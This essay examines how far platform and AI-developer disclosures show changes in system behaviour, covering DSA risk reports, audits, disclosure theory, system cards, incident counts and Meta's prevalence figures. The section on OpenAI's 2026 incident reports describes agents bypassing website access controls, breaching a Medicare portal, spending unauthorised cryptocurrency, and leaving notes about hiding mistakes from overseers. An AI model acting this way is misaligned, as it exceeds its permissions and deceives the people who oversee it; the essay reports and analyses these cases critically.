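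Bernard (2025) compared the 2024 and 2025 reports of the main social platforms in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* and found that many companies were still revising the structure, categories and data of their reports, or changing how much emphasis they gave to existing safeguards. A company that removes a passage about a safeguard may have dropped the safeguard or only shortened the report, and a new passage may describe something the company has done for years.

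### Baselines, amplification and tests of mitigation

Liberties and EPD name several things that an outsider would need but could not find. The first is a baseline, a measurement of the problem before the company acted. For example, TikTok presents its removal of harmful videos before anyone reports them as a sign that its moderation works. ECNL objects that TikTok does not estimate the total amount of illegal content, how much it missed or how many removals were mistaken. If TikTok removed 20% more videos next year, its moderation might have improved, or people might have uploaded 20% more rule-breaking videos.

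The reports also lack amplification rates, which measure how much a ranking system adds to the exposure of some kind of content. One way to define the rate is

A = (share of views in the ranked feed) / (share of views in a comparison feed)

where the comparison feed might show posts in order of time. Suppose that hostile political posts take up 6% of views in the ranked feed and would take up 3% in the comparison feed. A year later, after a bitter election campaign, the shares are 10% and 5%. People see far more hostility than before, but A is still 2, so there is no sign that the ranking favours it more than it did. If the shares were 10% and 3%, the ranking would be the likelier cause. The measure isn't perfect, because people who post for attention adapt to the ranking and so change both feeds. It would still separate supply from ranking much better than a description of how the recommender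 works, which is what most companies provide. ECNL found that companies shared nothing about the algorithms they use for purposes other than moderation, while Liberties and EPD credit TikTok and LinkedIn with fairly clear descriptions of theirs. Neither review found measurements of what the recommenders did.

A test of a mitigation would compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A company that limits repeated videos about dieting could introduce the limit for a random half of users first and count how many such videos each group sees. Both groups would have the same supply of videos in the same weeks, so a difference between them would be due to the limit. Companies may object to withholding a protection from some users, especially children, but they often release features gradually anyway, and a few weeks can be enough for a test. *Reasonable, proportionate and effective*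 (2025), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, adds a requirement from human rights law that a measure should also respect freedom of expression. A test could measure this too by counting the harmless videos that the limit suppressed.

Liberties and EPD go slightly too far when they write that companies provide no measurable outcome indicators. X reported that between July 2024 and June 2025, users appealed about 2% of the labels that restrict a post's reach, and that it overturned 1% of those labels on appeal. X takes this to mean the labels are about 99% accurate. But the figure covers only labels that users appealed, and X was judging its own decisions. If its reviewers became less willing to admit mistakes, the measured accuracy would rise.

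ECNL makes a similar mistake in the opposite direction when it contrasts TikTok's reversal rate of 43% in the first half of 2025 with the accuracy of over 98% that the company claims for its automated moderation. The two figures are compatible. If 98% of a million removals are correct, 20,000 people have had a post wrongly removed. If three-quarters of them complain, and 2% of the other 980,000 do, 15,000 complaints will be justified and 19,600 won't, so 43% will succeed. ECNL has a stronger point when it asks why neither TikTok nor YouTube discussed its reversal rate in its risk assessment, since both had already published the numbers in separate transparency reports. In the same six months, YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions after 483,750 complaints, and TikTok restored about 1.3 million items after just over 3 million.

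### What the reports did disclose

The assessments contain facts that outsiders would struggle to find elsewhere. Meta's 2025 report mentions that the company cannot use its harmful-content classifiers in Facebook Groups "due to legal restrictions". This describes a layer of the deployed system, and researchers can infer from it that Facebook may treat the same post differently inside a Group and outside one.

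Comparing risk assessments from different years can also show what a company has started to worry about. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies had treated generative AI as an emerging threat in 2025 and now considered it across all kinds of harm. Google added the risks of people using AI when thinking about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Snapchat added the risk of children being recruited into crime. These additions are good evidence that the companies' view of the risks has changed, but they don't show whether the products have changed.

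Some of the new figures could become useful for tracking change if companies keep reporting them. TikTok reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether this covers all the synthetic videos on the platform. To show that its detection had improved, TikTok would also have to estimate how many synthetic videos it missed.

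Risk assessments can omit known changes. YouTube removed gender identity from its hate speech policy, and LinkedIn dropped its ban on misgendering transgender people. Bernard found neither change in the companies' 2025 reports. He also notes that YouTube removed about a quarter as many comments for hate speech in the first quarter of 2025 as in the second quarter of 2024, but slightly more videos. YouTube may have enforced its rules on comments less strictly, or spammers may have posted fewer hateful comments. A risk assessment would have been the natural place to explain the difference.

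X's 2026 report has a related weakness. In it, X acknowledges that AI features can make it easier to produce "synthetic intimate imagery", the subject of the Commission's Grok investigation. But according to Scott and Jahangir, X mostly attributes the risk to images people make with other companies' tools. Someone trying to learn how Grok had changed since the scandal would have wanted the report to focus on images made with Grok.

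The companies can fairly reply that nobody has told them which figures to publish. ECNL itself urges the Commission to set clear standards, and doubts that later rounds will improve without them. The rules were also changing. LinkedIn noted that the Commission published its guidelines on protecting minors just as the company was writing its 2025 report.

The Commission sees more than the public does, because it has the unredacted reports and can demand further information. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023 based partly on X's first assessment. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the Commission's preliminary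 finding last month that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommender can lead people into long runs of videos about sadness or body image. TikTok had described its recommender more clearly than most platforms, but the Commission wanted an assessment of the recommender's effects on users.

The European Commission has also compared reports from several years. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual reports. The Commission treats this as a sign that Meta failed to learn from experience. But Meta could have improved its system and still seen no change in risk if scammers improved at the same pace. So the Commission also relies on evidence from outside the reports, including Meta's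 answers to its questions and complaints passed on by three national regulators. It concludes that millions of these advertisements were shown billions of times in the EU. Meta can still contest the findings.

### Meta's looser rules on hateful conduct

In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules to allow more derogatory language, particularly about immigrants and transgender people. The change is a good test of the reports because its date and direction are known and Meta chose to address it. The new rules also changed Facebook's behaviour as soon as Meta used them to decide what to remove.

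Bernard quotes Meta's 2025 report, in which the company renamed the risk category from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct" to match its new rules. Meta said it wanted "to enable more public debate" and "to reduce possible over-enforcement". It also said it had assessed the risks before making the change and had adopted "reasonable, proportionate, and effective mitigations".

The last phrase repeats the wording of the DSA almost exactly, so readers learn that Meta believes it has complied with the law, but not what the mitigations were or what they achieved. Bernard quotes no figures to support the phrase, and Liberties and EPD found that the mitigation measures in Meta's reports were generally "disconnected from measurable outcome data". ECNL makes a similar complaint about the moderation passages in the Facebook and Instagram reports, which list errors that "can manifest" without giving the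 number that did.

The claim may still be true. Companies must keep the documents behind their assessments and show them to regulators on request, so the Commission can find out whether Meta made an assessment before January and what it predicted, but the public has to rely on Meta's word. The duty to assess in advance may not have applied at all, because the law refers to new functionality and Meta had changed a rule.

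Meta could have produced better evidence without much difficulty. It already labels samples of posts to estimate prevalence, so it could have labelled samples from before and after the change under both the old rules and the new ones. Applying the old rules to both samples would show how much more of the formerly banned language people were seeing, whereas using only the new rules could make prevalence look flat or even lower. Meta's report also describes an effort in late 2024 to reverse what it considered excessive enforcement, so moderators may already have been removing less by January. Meta would have to account for this to isolate the effect of the January decision.

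Some omissions and changes in emphasis in the report are informative to readers who know the background. Meta no longer mentions its Civil Rights team, which it disbanded, or the civil rights training that its staff used to have to take. The report still covers fact-checking, but less prominently, after Meta ended it in the United States. In each case, outsiders knew about the decision from other sources and could then recognise its effect on the report. Inferring the decisions from the report alone would have been risky.

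### What auditors and the Board check

An auditor with access to a company's records could supply the evidence that the public version lacks. In the first year, the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits. Albert read all 19 and found that the auditors had mostly checked procedures, such as whether a company had documented its assessment and linked each risk to a measure. Such audits can establish that a process exists, but they don't test whether a measure changed what users saw.

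Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts negative conclusions in all but one of the 19 audit reports. However, only X received any on the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

X's auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly examined how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to risk. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but could not produce the document. FTI also criticised X for treating its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, only as a safeguard. FTI expected X to also consider the harm those posts could still do.

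X declined to act on these findings. It argued that the scope of the duties was uncertain and that the Commission, which was already investigating X, might reach a different view. For the second round, X hired another auditor, BDO. An industry group whose members include BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditors haven't seen. BDO followed that advice. In the first round, auditors had withheld conclusions on systemic risks for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress for the same reason.

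X's audit result on these duties therefore went from a negative opinion to no opinion. This does not show whether X's behaviour changed, because the auditor and its policy on giving opinions had both changed. Albert argues that the practice removes scrutiny where it is needed most, and that companies can too easily replace an inconvenient auditor. The DSA allows companies to switch auditors, and regular rotation can protect an auditor's independence, so the switch would be less troubling if BDO had reached its own conclusion. Pornhub's audits are easier to compare from year to year. FTI has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years running, and the company still refuses to introduce age verification across its site. Because the auditor and the disputed measure stayed the same, this is reasonable evidence that Pornhub has not changed on this point.

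The European Board for Digital Services also reviews the reports with the Commission. Its first overview, in November 2025, drew on a year of work by regulators to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks in the assessments (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). The Board stated that it was not judging compliance or giving companies guidance, and it listed mitigation measures without assessing how well they worked. Caution made some sense at that stage, because investigations were under way and there was little agreement on methods. But *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique based on the first two rounds, argues that the Board has to examine companies' accounts critically and make more use of outside research. Because the overview covers risks common to many services, it also can't show how any one service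 has changed.

### The dispute over X's first assessment

On 26 September 2023, twelve days after the Commission received X's first assessment, a journalist requested a copy under the EU's rules on access to documents to avoid the delay in publication. The Commission refused without examining which parts were sensitive. It presumed that releasing any of the report would harm X's commercial interests and, later, that it would also harm the Commission's own investigation.

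The Commission argued, plausibly, that companies would be less open with regulators if their submissions could become public, that early publicity might interfere with the auditors' work, and that X would lose the chance to make its own redactions. But the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in her recommendation that the DSA requires companies to publish these reports whether or not an investigation is under way, so they can hardly expect the whole text to stay secret. She asked the Commission to assess the document part by part.

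The Commission did not accept this, and argued that wanting to scrutinise a platform's compliance was a private interest. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), Anjinho rejected that argument and closed the case on 7 May with a finding of maladministration. By then X had published its redacted version, but the journalist complained that key parts were missing. The Commission told her it had not contested the redactions.

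Outsiders who find no baseline in X's report therefore can't be sure whether X never measured one or removed it before publication. Bernard found that X still redacts its moderation figures extensively in later reports, so the same doubt applies to them. ECNL and Liberties are right about what companies disclose, but their criticisms don't prove that the companies or the Commission lack the data.

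### ChatGPT and the search-engine label

ChatGPT is the first general-purpose chatbot to come under these duties. PPC Land gives the compliance deadline as the end of December 2026, not January 2027. Both dates probably refer to the same deadline, because the European Commission allows four months from notification and announced the designation on 31 August.

OpenAI's first assessment is not due before then, and the public may wait much longer to read it. X published its first report 19 months after its designation. At that pace, ChatGPT's would appear in spring 2028, although OpenAI is free to publish sooner.

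The scope of the assessment is less certain. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it can search the web, and OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users of that function in the EU. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* says that, on a narrow reading, a request for the names of local candidates would fall under the new duties, but a conversation about whom to vote for might not. Christel Schaldemose, who helped to negotiate the DSA in the European Parliament, fears that emotional dependency and manipulative design will escape the strictest rules.

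The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says that it can investigate the functions behind it and, where applicable, "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that a broader reading is possible, in which the chat function could count as such a system, because the law also covers risks from a service's related systems. They also note a precedent against this reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. The full text of the decision may settle some of this, but the Commission had not published it when The Next Web wrote about the decision.

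On the narrow reading, OpenAI would not have had to cover the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, because flattery in an ordinary conversation has nothing to do with web search. On the broad reading, the update would have belonged in the next yearly assessment. OpenAI still might not have assessed it before launch, because it expected the effect to be subtle and so would have had little reason to think a critical impact was likely.

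## Which results get published, and when

Facebook released its first public *Widely Viewed Content Report* in August 2021, but it had already prepared one for January to March. The most-viewed link in that earlier report, seen by nearly 54 million American accounts, led to a news story about a Florida doctor who had died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination.

The New York Times obtained the report and some internal emails about it. According to its story, reprinted in the Qatar Tribune as *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, Facebook was close to releasing the report but shelved it after executives debated whether it would cause a public relations problem. Alex Schultz, the chief marketing officer, had argued for publishing it but eventually agreed to wait. The day after the story appeared, Facebook's spokesperson Andy Stone posted a link to the report.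 The link later expired, but Hendrix (2021) republished the file in *Document*.

Most of the report was harmless. The top links led mainly to recipes and other non-political pages, and even the story about the doctor was accurate. Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* notes that the original version stated that nobody had found a connection between the vaccine and the death. Opponents of vaccination still shared it widely. The 19th most-viewed Page belonged to The Epoch Times, which Facebook had barred from advertising. A couple of awkward entries were enough for Facebook to withhold the report, so publication depended from the start on what the figures showed.

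Stone said that Facebook had waited to make "key fixes to the system". According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Releases Shelved Transparency Report on Its Most Popular Posts*, he told the Washington Post that one of them concerned a technical bug but did not elaborate. CJR's *Facebook “transparency report” turns out to be anything but* (2021) took him to mean the way Facebook's systems reported views. But Stone also wrote that the company had been "cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company", which sounds more like a change to the feed. If Facebook corrected its counting, the figures for the two quarters may not be comparable. If it changed the ranking, the published series began after the feed's behaviour had changed, and Facebook had held back the figures from before the change.

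The two reports don't settle whether Facebook was showing people less of The Epoch Times. Gizmodo found their formats nearly identical. The Times noted that an Epoch Times subscription link had 44.2 million viewers in the second quarter, about half as many as The Epoch Times's Trending World Page had in the first. But the Page's total of 81.4 million includes everyone who saw any of its posts, while the other figure is for a single link, so the difference is not evidence that Facebook was showing the newspaper less.

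### When silence is bad news

In the simplest economic model of disclosure, Facebook would have gained nothing by withholding the report. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published this result in 1981. *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), explains it with a manager who wants to sell a firm at the highest possible price. The manager knows the firm's value and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Buyers know only that the value lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

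If every manager stayed silent, buyers would pay the average value, 1/2. Managers whose firms are worth more than that would therefore prove it. Buyers would then realise that a silent firm must be worth less than 1/2 and would offer only 1/4, so managers with firms worth between 1/4 and 1/2 would disclose too. The offer for a silent firm would keep halving until only the worst possible firm had no reason to disclose, a process economists call unravelling.

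Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes the buyer's attitude at the end of this process as "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that a salesman who withholds information is hiding something very unfavourable. This result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing. In the spring of 2021, Facebook's readers could not tell that the report was missing because they did not know it existed.

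Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information, and one of them fits this case. If investors don't know whether a manager has any information, a manager with bad news can hide among those who have nothing to disclose. Jiang's example can include this doubt. Let q be the probability, in the buyers' eyes, that the manager has proof of the firm's value. Informed managers then stay silent whenever the value is below

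v* = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

When q is 100%, the threshold is zero and everyone discloses, as before. When q is 90%, the threshold is 0.24, so almost a quarter of informed managers stay silent even though buyers are nearly sure that managers are informed. When q is 50%, the threshold is 0.41.

A company can also avoid having results to disclose by not running the test. Economists have pointed out that a seller may choose not to test a product because customers would later demand the results. Similarly, an AI developer that never measures sycophancy has no score to publish or withhold.

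### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Unravelling also depends on how people interpret silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, where 324 people played 45 rounds of a game in pairs. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should report it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

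Senders reported about 95% of fours and fives but only 44.5% of twos and 11% of ones. When a sender said nothing and the players didn't learn the true number afterwards, receivers guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average. The reporting rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged roughly 1.7 across all the sessions. Receivers treated silence as bad news but still guessed too high, so senders with a two could profit from hiding it.

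When players learned the true number after every round, the average guess after silence fell to 1.9, and by the end they were behaving as the theory predicted. A table of how often senders had hidden each number, shown near the end of the session, did not have the same effect. Jin and colleagues also found that many people who were too trusting as receivers were shrewd as senders, so they understood why someone would hide a low number but did not apply this when guessing.

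A regulator or a specialist journalist may be harder to fool than the players, who were mostly undergraduates playing for about $27. But readers of transparency reports get much less feedback than even the first group of players, who at least knew when a sender had stayed silent. Readers learned about the report Facebook had withheld only because someone gave it to a newspaper.

### What a reader should conclude

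A numerical example helps show how much a company's silence should change a reader's mind. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of having got worse over the past six months, and its company publishes good results 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. Out of 100 such systems, 70 did not get worse, and their companies publish reports on 63 of them. The other 30 did get worse, and reports appear on nine of those.

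Nine of the 72 published reports concern a system that got worse. A reader who knows that a report is out but has not read it should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of a decline from 30% to 9/72, or 12.5%. For the 28 systems without a report, the chance is 21/28, or 75%. Someone who studied only the published reports would find that 12.5% of systems had got worse, when the true share is 30%.

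The 75% figure assumes that the company was certain to have results. If there was only an even chance that it had measured anything, silence raises the probability of a decline from 30% to about 40%. If the chance was one in ten, the probability rises to 31%. If nobody had any reason to expect a report, silence is not evidence of a decline and the probability stays at 30%.

People started to ask about Facebook's silence in the spring of 2021 only after it had published a report. Pixel Envy's *Facebook Shelved an Earlier ‘Widely Viewed Content’ Report Because It Looked Bad* noted that people had questioned why the first edition began with April rather than January. The post also asked whether Facebook would drop the reports to avoid more bad press. That suspicion was reasonable, because even a firm with good results can have a motive to stay silent, since publishing now makes it harder to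 explain publishing nothing later.

A regular schedule makes a missing report informative, even when the company chooses everything else in its reports. To its credit, Meta kept its series going, so readers would now notice a missing quarter, even with half-yearly releases. The DSA's yearly risk assessments have a similar effect.

### Late and missing system cards

AI developers have published enough system cards that people notice when one is missing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could first use the model. xAI published its card for Grok 4 that same year, roughly six weeks after launch.

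OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model, so the missing card is weak evidence of bad results. Still, customers moving from GPT-4o had less to compare, and OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier models. xAI's delay is harder to interpret, because the company may have had poor results, unfinished tests or too few people to write the document.

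A developer's record helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that a new model is worse than the last. One developer publishes the card on launch day for 95% of models that are no worse and 60% of models that are worse. If its card is late, the chance that the model is worse rises to 77%. Another developer is late half the time whatever the results, so a late card leaves the chance at 30%. A late card therefore justifies more suspicion when it comes from the first developer, though this is a little unfair on a developer that is usually punctual.

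In theory, late disclosure isn't always a bad sign. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) modelled managers who receive several pieces of news over time, and in the 2014 published version, investors react more favourably to a late disclosure than to an early one. But managers in their model can receive the news late. A developer that tests an AI model properly before launch has the main results by launch day, so it can't explain a delay of several weeks by saying it has only just learned them. If testing finished after launch, people were using the model before its developer knew the results.

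### What a rising count of incidents means

System cards have a natural publication date, the day of the launch, but AI developers have had no such date for disclosing that a model misbehaved. In early September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had written about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The company's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026).

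OpenAI published a disclosure policy in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six reports. It also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Outsiders had sometimes reported incidents before OpenAI did. The policy is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose a case.

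By 16 October the total had reached 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the cases occurred in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it.

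The number of published cases depends on three things:

D = I × d × p

Here I is the number of incidents, d is the share that the company detects, and p is the share of detected incidents that it publishes. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents in six months, detects 5% of them and publishes 10% of those, so it publishes five. In the next six months it has only 500 incidents, but it detects 20% and publishes 30% of those. It now publishes 30, six times as many, although incidents have halved.

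In 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning, and the September policy gave staff a regular way to publish what they found. The company added four cases in October, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. The wider monitoring and the policy are probably the main reasons the list grew so quickly that autumn, since incidents from May and June aren't evidence that models were behaving worse in September. Misaligned behaviour may still have increased earlier in the year, when OpenAI may have missed incidents that its current monitoring would catch.

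The dates could also mislead in the opposite direction. Recent incidents have had less time to come to light, so the fact that most cases date from May and June doesn't show that OpenAI has since fixed the problem. It has taken some steps that should help, such as cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. But suppose ten incidents happen every month, and the company finds 20% of them within one month, 40% within two, 70% within three and 90% within four. At the end of September, its list would contain nine incidents from June, seven from July, four from August and two from September. The list would seem to show a steep decline even though incidents were just as frequent. Epidemiologists correct for the same kind of delay when they estimate how many people are falling ill now, but they need to know how long past cases took to appear. OpenAI could make a similar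 correction possible by always giving the dates on which an incident happened, was discovered and became public.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. One of the first six reports covers 27 occasions when a version of Astra in training left itself notes, some telling it not to be subservient to people. Another covers notes about hiding mistakes from human overseers, which OpenAI says happened "many" times. The list of 19 is therefore as much a list of types of misbehaviour as a count of events. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those episodes may turn out to be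 trivial, and a single case can involve several organisations, so neither number shows how much OpenAI has left out. They do show that the published cases were selected from a much larger body of material, and only OpenAI knows how it selected them.

Many of the published cases happened in training or evaluation, some with models that OpenAI had not released, so they may not show how its products behave for customers. A rise in such cases could mean that a future product will behave worse, or that OpenAI caught the problem before release. To measure a trend in the deployed system, OpenAI would have to publish a rate, such as incidents per million customer tasks, using the same monitoring and the same definition of an incident each time.

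Individual reports are more useful than the total. The report on the cryptocurrency wallet establishes on its own that a model from this family can reason its way into spending someone else's money. The model's written reasoning includes doubts about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Organisations affected by an incident need to know about it long before anyone can measure a trend. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September. Better detection would have shortened that delay, and so would a legal duty to report the breach.

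### What the law makes developers report

Three sets of rules limit what AI developers can withhold. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's text closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it, as OpenAI has, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

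| | Incidents that require a report | Changes to a model that require a new document | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer. Deadline: 15 days | A "substantially modified" model, by the developer's own criteria | The document on the model; a yearly summary of incidents from 2027, without names |
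| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same list. Deadline: 72 hours | As in California | The document on the model; yearly reports from a state office |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches. Deadline: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Anything that materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable | A summary of the document, where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |

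The legal thresholds for incidents are high. In California, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single event. Deception counts as an incident only if the model uses it to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI used its own label, "critical", for two of its October cases, but neither would obviously be a "critical safety incident" under California law. Constantin argues that the wiki posts fit neither relevant category in the EU code, because they were not clearly a security breach or a serious harm.

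The deadlines would also have done little to shorten the slowest part of the process, the time between an incident and its discovery, because they start only when the company learns of the incident. If OpenAI discovers in September what an agent did in June, even New York's 72-hour deadline starts in September.

The California and New York rules on model changes depend heavily on the developer's judgment. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a document, which can be a system card, before or when it launches a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a six-week delay like xAI's could now break the law. But the act doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. A company that decides only a new round of training counts could rewrite the system prompt or change the filters without publishing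 anything.

The EU code is more specific. Its examples of changes that can require an updated report include further training, access to new tools and more computing power per answer, so it covers some changes that leave the weights alone. With some exceptions, developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. (The European Commission has a separate numerical test, based on whether a modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. It decides when another company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it, not when the original developer must report a change.)

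OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the EU code and SB 53 all focus on extreme dangers. The framework's risk tiers are cyber offence, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which match the four risks named in the EU code. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to compare a new model with its predecessor, so a model card can meet the legal minimum without giving any information about behaviour change.

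The laws do help with two of the conditions for unravelling. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings developers closer to Jiang's manager, who can stay silent but can't lie. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Readers can then see that something is missing, as Milgrom's buyer must be able to.

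Incident reports are different because they go to officials. California exempts them from its public records law, and the EU code sends them to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. Regulators will be able to treat a developer's silence as a statement that it knows of no qualifying incident, and penalise the developer if that statement is false. The public will mostly see yearly summaries. If California's figure rises from three incidents to nine, readers won't know which models were involved, and they will have the same trouble telling whether incidents became more common or detection improved.

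## How the choice of measure hides or creates a trend

A company can publish every result on schedule and still shape the trend, even unintentionally, by what it chooses to count. Meta writes Facebook's rules, enforces them and estimates how much content breaks them, so a change to the rules, their enforcement or the estimation method can change the published rate.

### How prevalence works

Meta can't check every view on Facebook, so it takes a sample, has reviewers label the content, and calculates the share of views that contained violations of its rules. This is difficult because violations are rare. If the true prevalence is 0.10%, a random sample of 10,000 views should contain about 10 violations, but could easily contain 4 or 16 by chance. To estimate the rate to within 0.005 percentage points, a platform would need to sample about 1.5 million views. It needs fewer if it samples more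 heavily from posts that software flags as suspicious and then gives those posts less weight in the average.

The reported trend also depends on the rules. Suppose ten in every 10,000 views are of content that breaks them, a prevalence of 0.10%. The company then narrows the rules so that four of those ten no longer count, and over the same months views of this kind of content grow by half. Under the old rules, 15 views in 10,000 would now count, or 0.15%. Under the new rules only nine do, so the company reports a fall from 0.10% to 0.09%. These views could grow by two-thirds before the published rate rose above 0.10%.

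Reviewers' errors can change the reported rate even when the rules stay the same. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless view in 2,000 as a violation, a true rate of 0.10% is reported as about 0.15%. They can also miss violations. Instagram's nudity figure rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, and Meta suggested that better reviewer training explained the rise. If training explains all of it, and the retrained reviewers aren't mislabelling harmless posts, then the earlier figures were 22–45% too low because reviewers had been missing that share of the views they now count.

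Meta gave similar explanations three quarters in a row. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the rise in Instagram's nudity figure to improvements in measurement and said there was "no actual increase in views". For the third quarter, Meta attributed rises in nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and in bullying on Facebook, largely to reviewer training and new review procedures. Each explanation is plausible, but readers cannot separate the effect of the training from a real increase.

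AI tools may make this harder, because Meta now uses them both to enforce its rules and to help measure prevalence. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views break a rule and a language model can recognise 60 of them. If Meta uses the model to remove posts, the other 40 remain, and the true prevalence is 0.04%. If the same model then labels the sample, it will miss those 40 again and the measured prevalence will be close to zero. Meta could reduce this risk by using different models for the two jobs, or by having people label part of the sample.

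### Meta's rates after January 2025

When Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, it also began to enforce many other rules less aggressively. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes what the company did in the United States to make fewer mistakes. Meta switched off automated systems that were wrong too often, required more certainty before removing a post, and sometimes added several layers of review. It also relied more on users to report less serious violations. These are changes in behaviour, because Facebook now leaves up some posts it would have removed in December 2024.

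Meta reported that prevalence stayed "largely unchanged for most problem areas". Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* drew attention to the exceptions, which came as Meta was taking down less content overall. Bullying and harassment rose slightly on Facebook, and so did violent and graphic content. The second of these has changed a great deal since:

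| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more of it; Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | a rise, with no figure in Meta's summary | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and labelling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
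| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

In all four of its 2025 summaries, Meta compared prevalence with the previous quarter and described it as broadly consistent, with a few exceptions. But over the six quarters in the table, the published rate for violent content roughly tripled.

The threefold increase may overstate how much more violence users saw, because the largest figures came after Meta changed how reviewers label the samples, and AI may have helped produce the last one. But some of the increase was real, and Meta's own decisions caused part of it. Meta blamed its effort to reduce mistakes for some of the rise in the first quarter of 2025 and for the rise in the second. It then took steps to limit the damage. Meta had little reason to blame its own policy for a bad result unless it had evidence.

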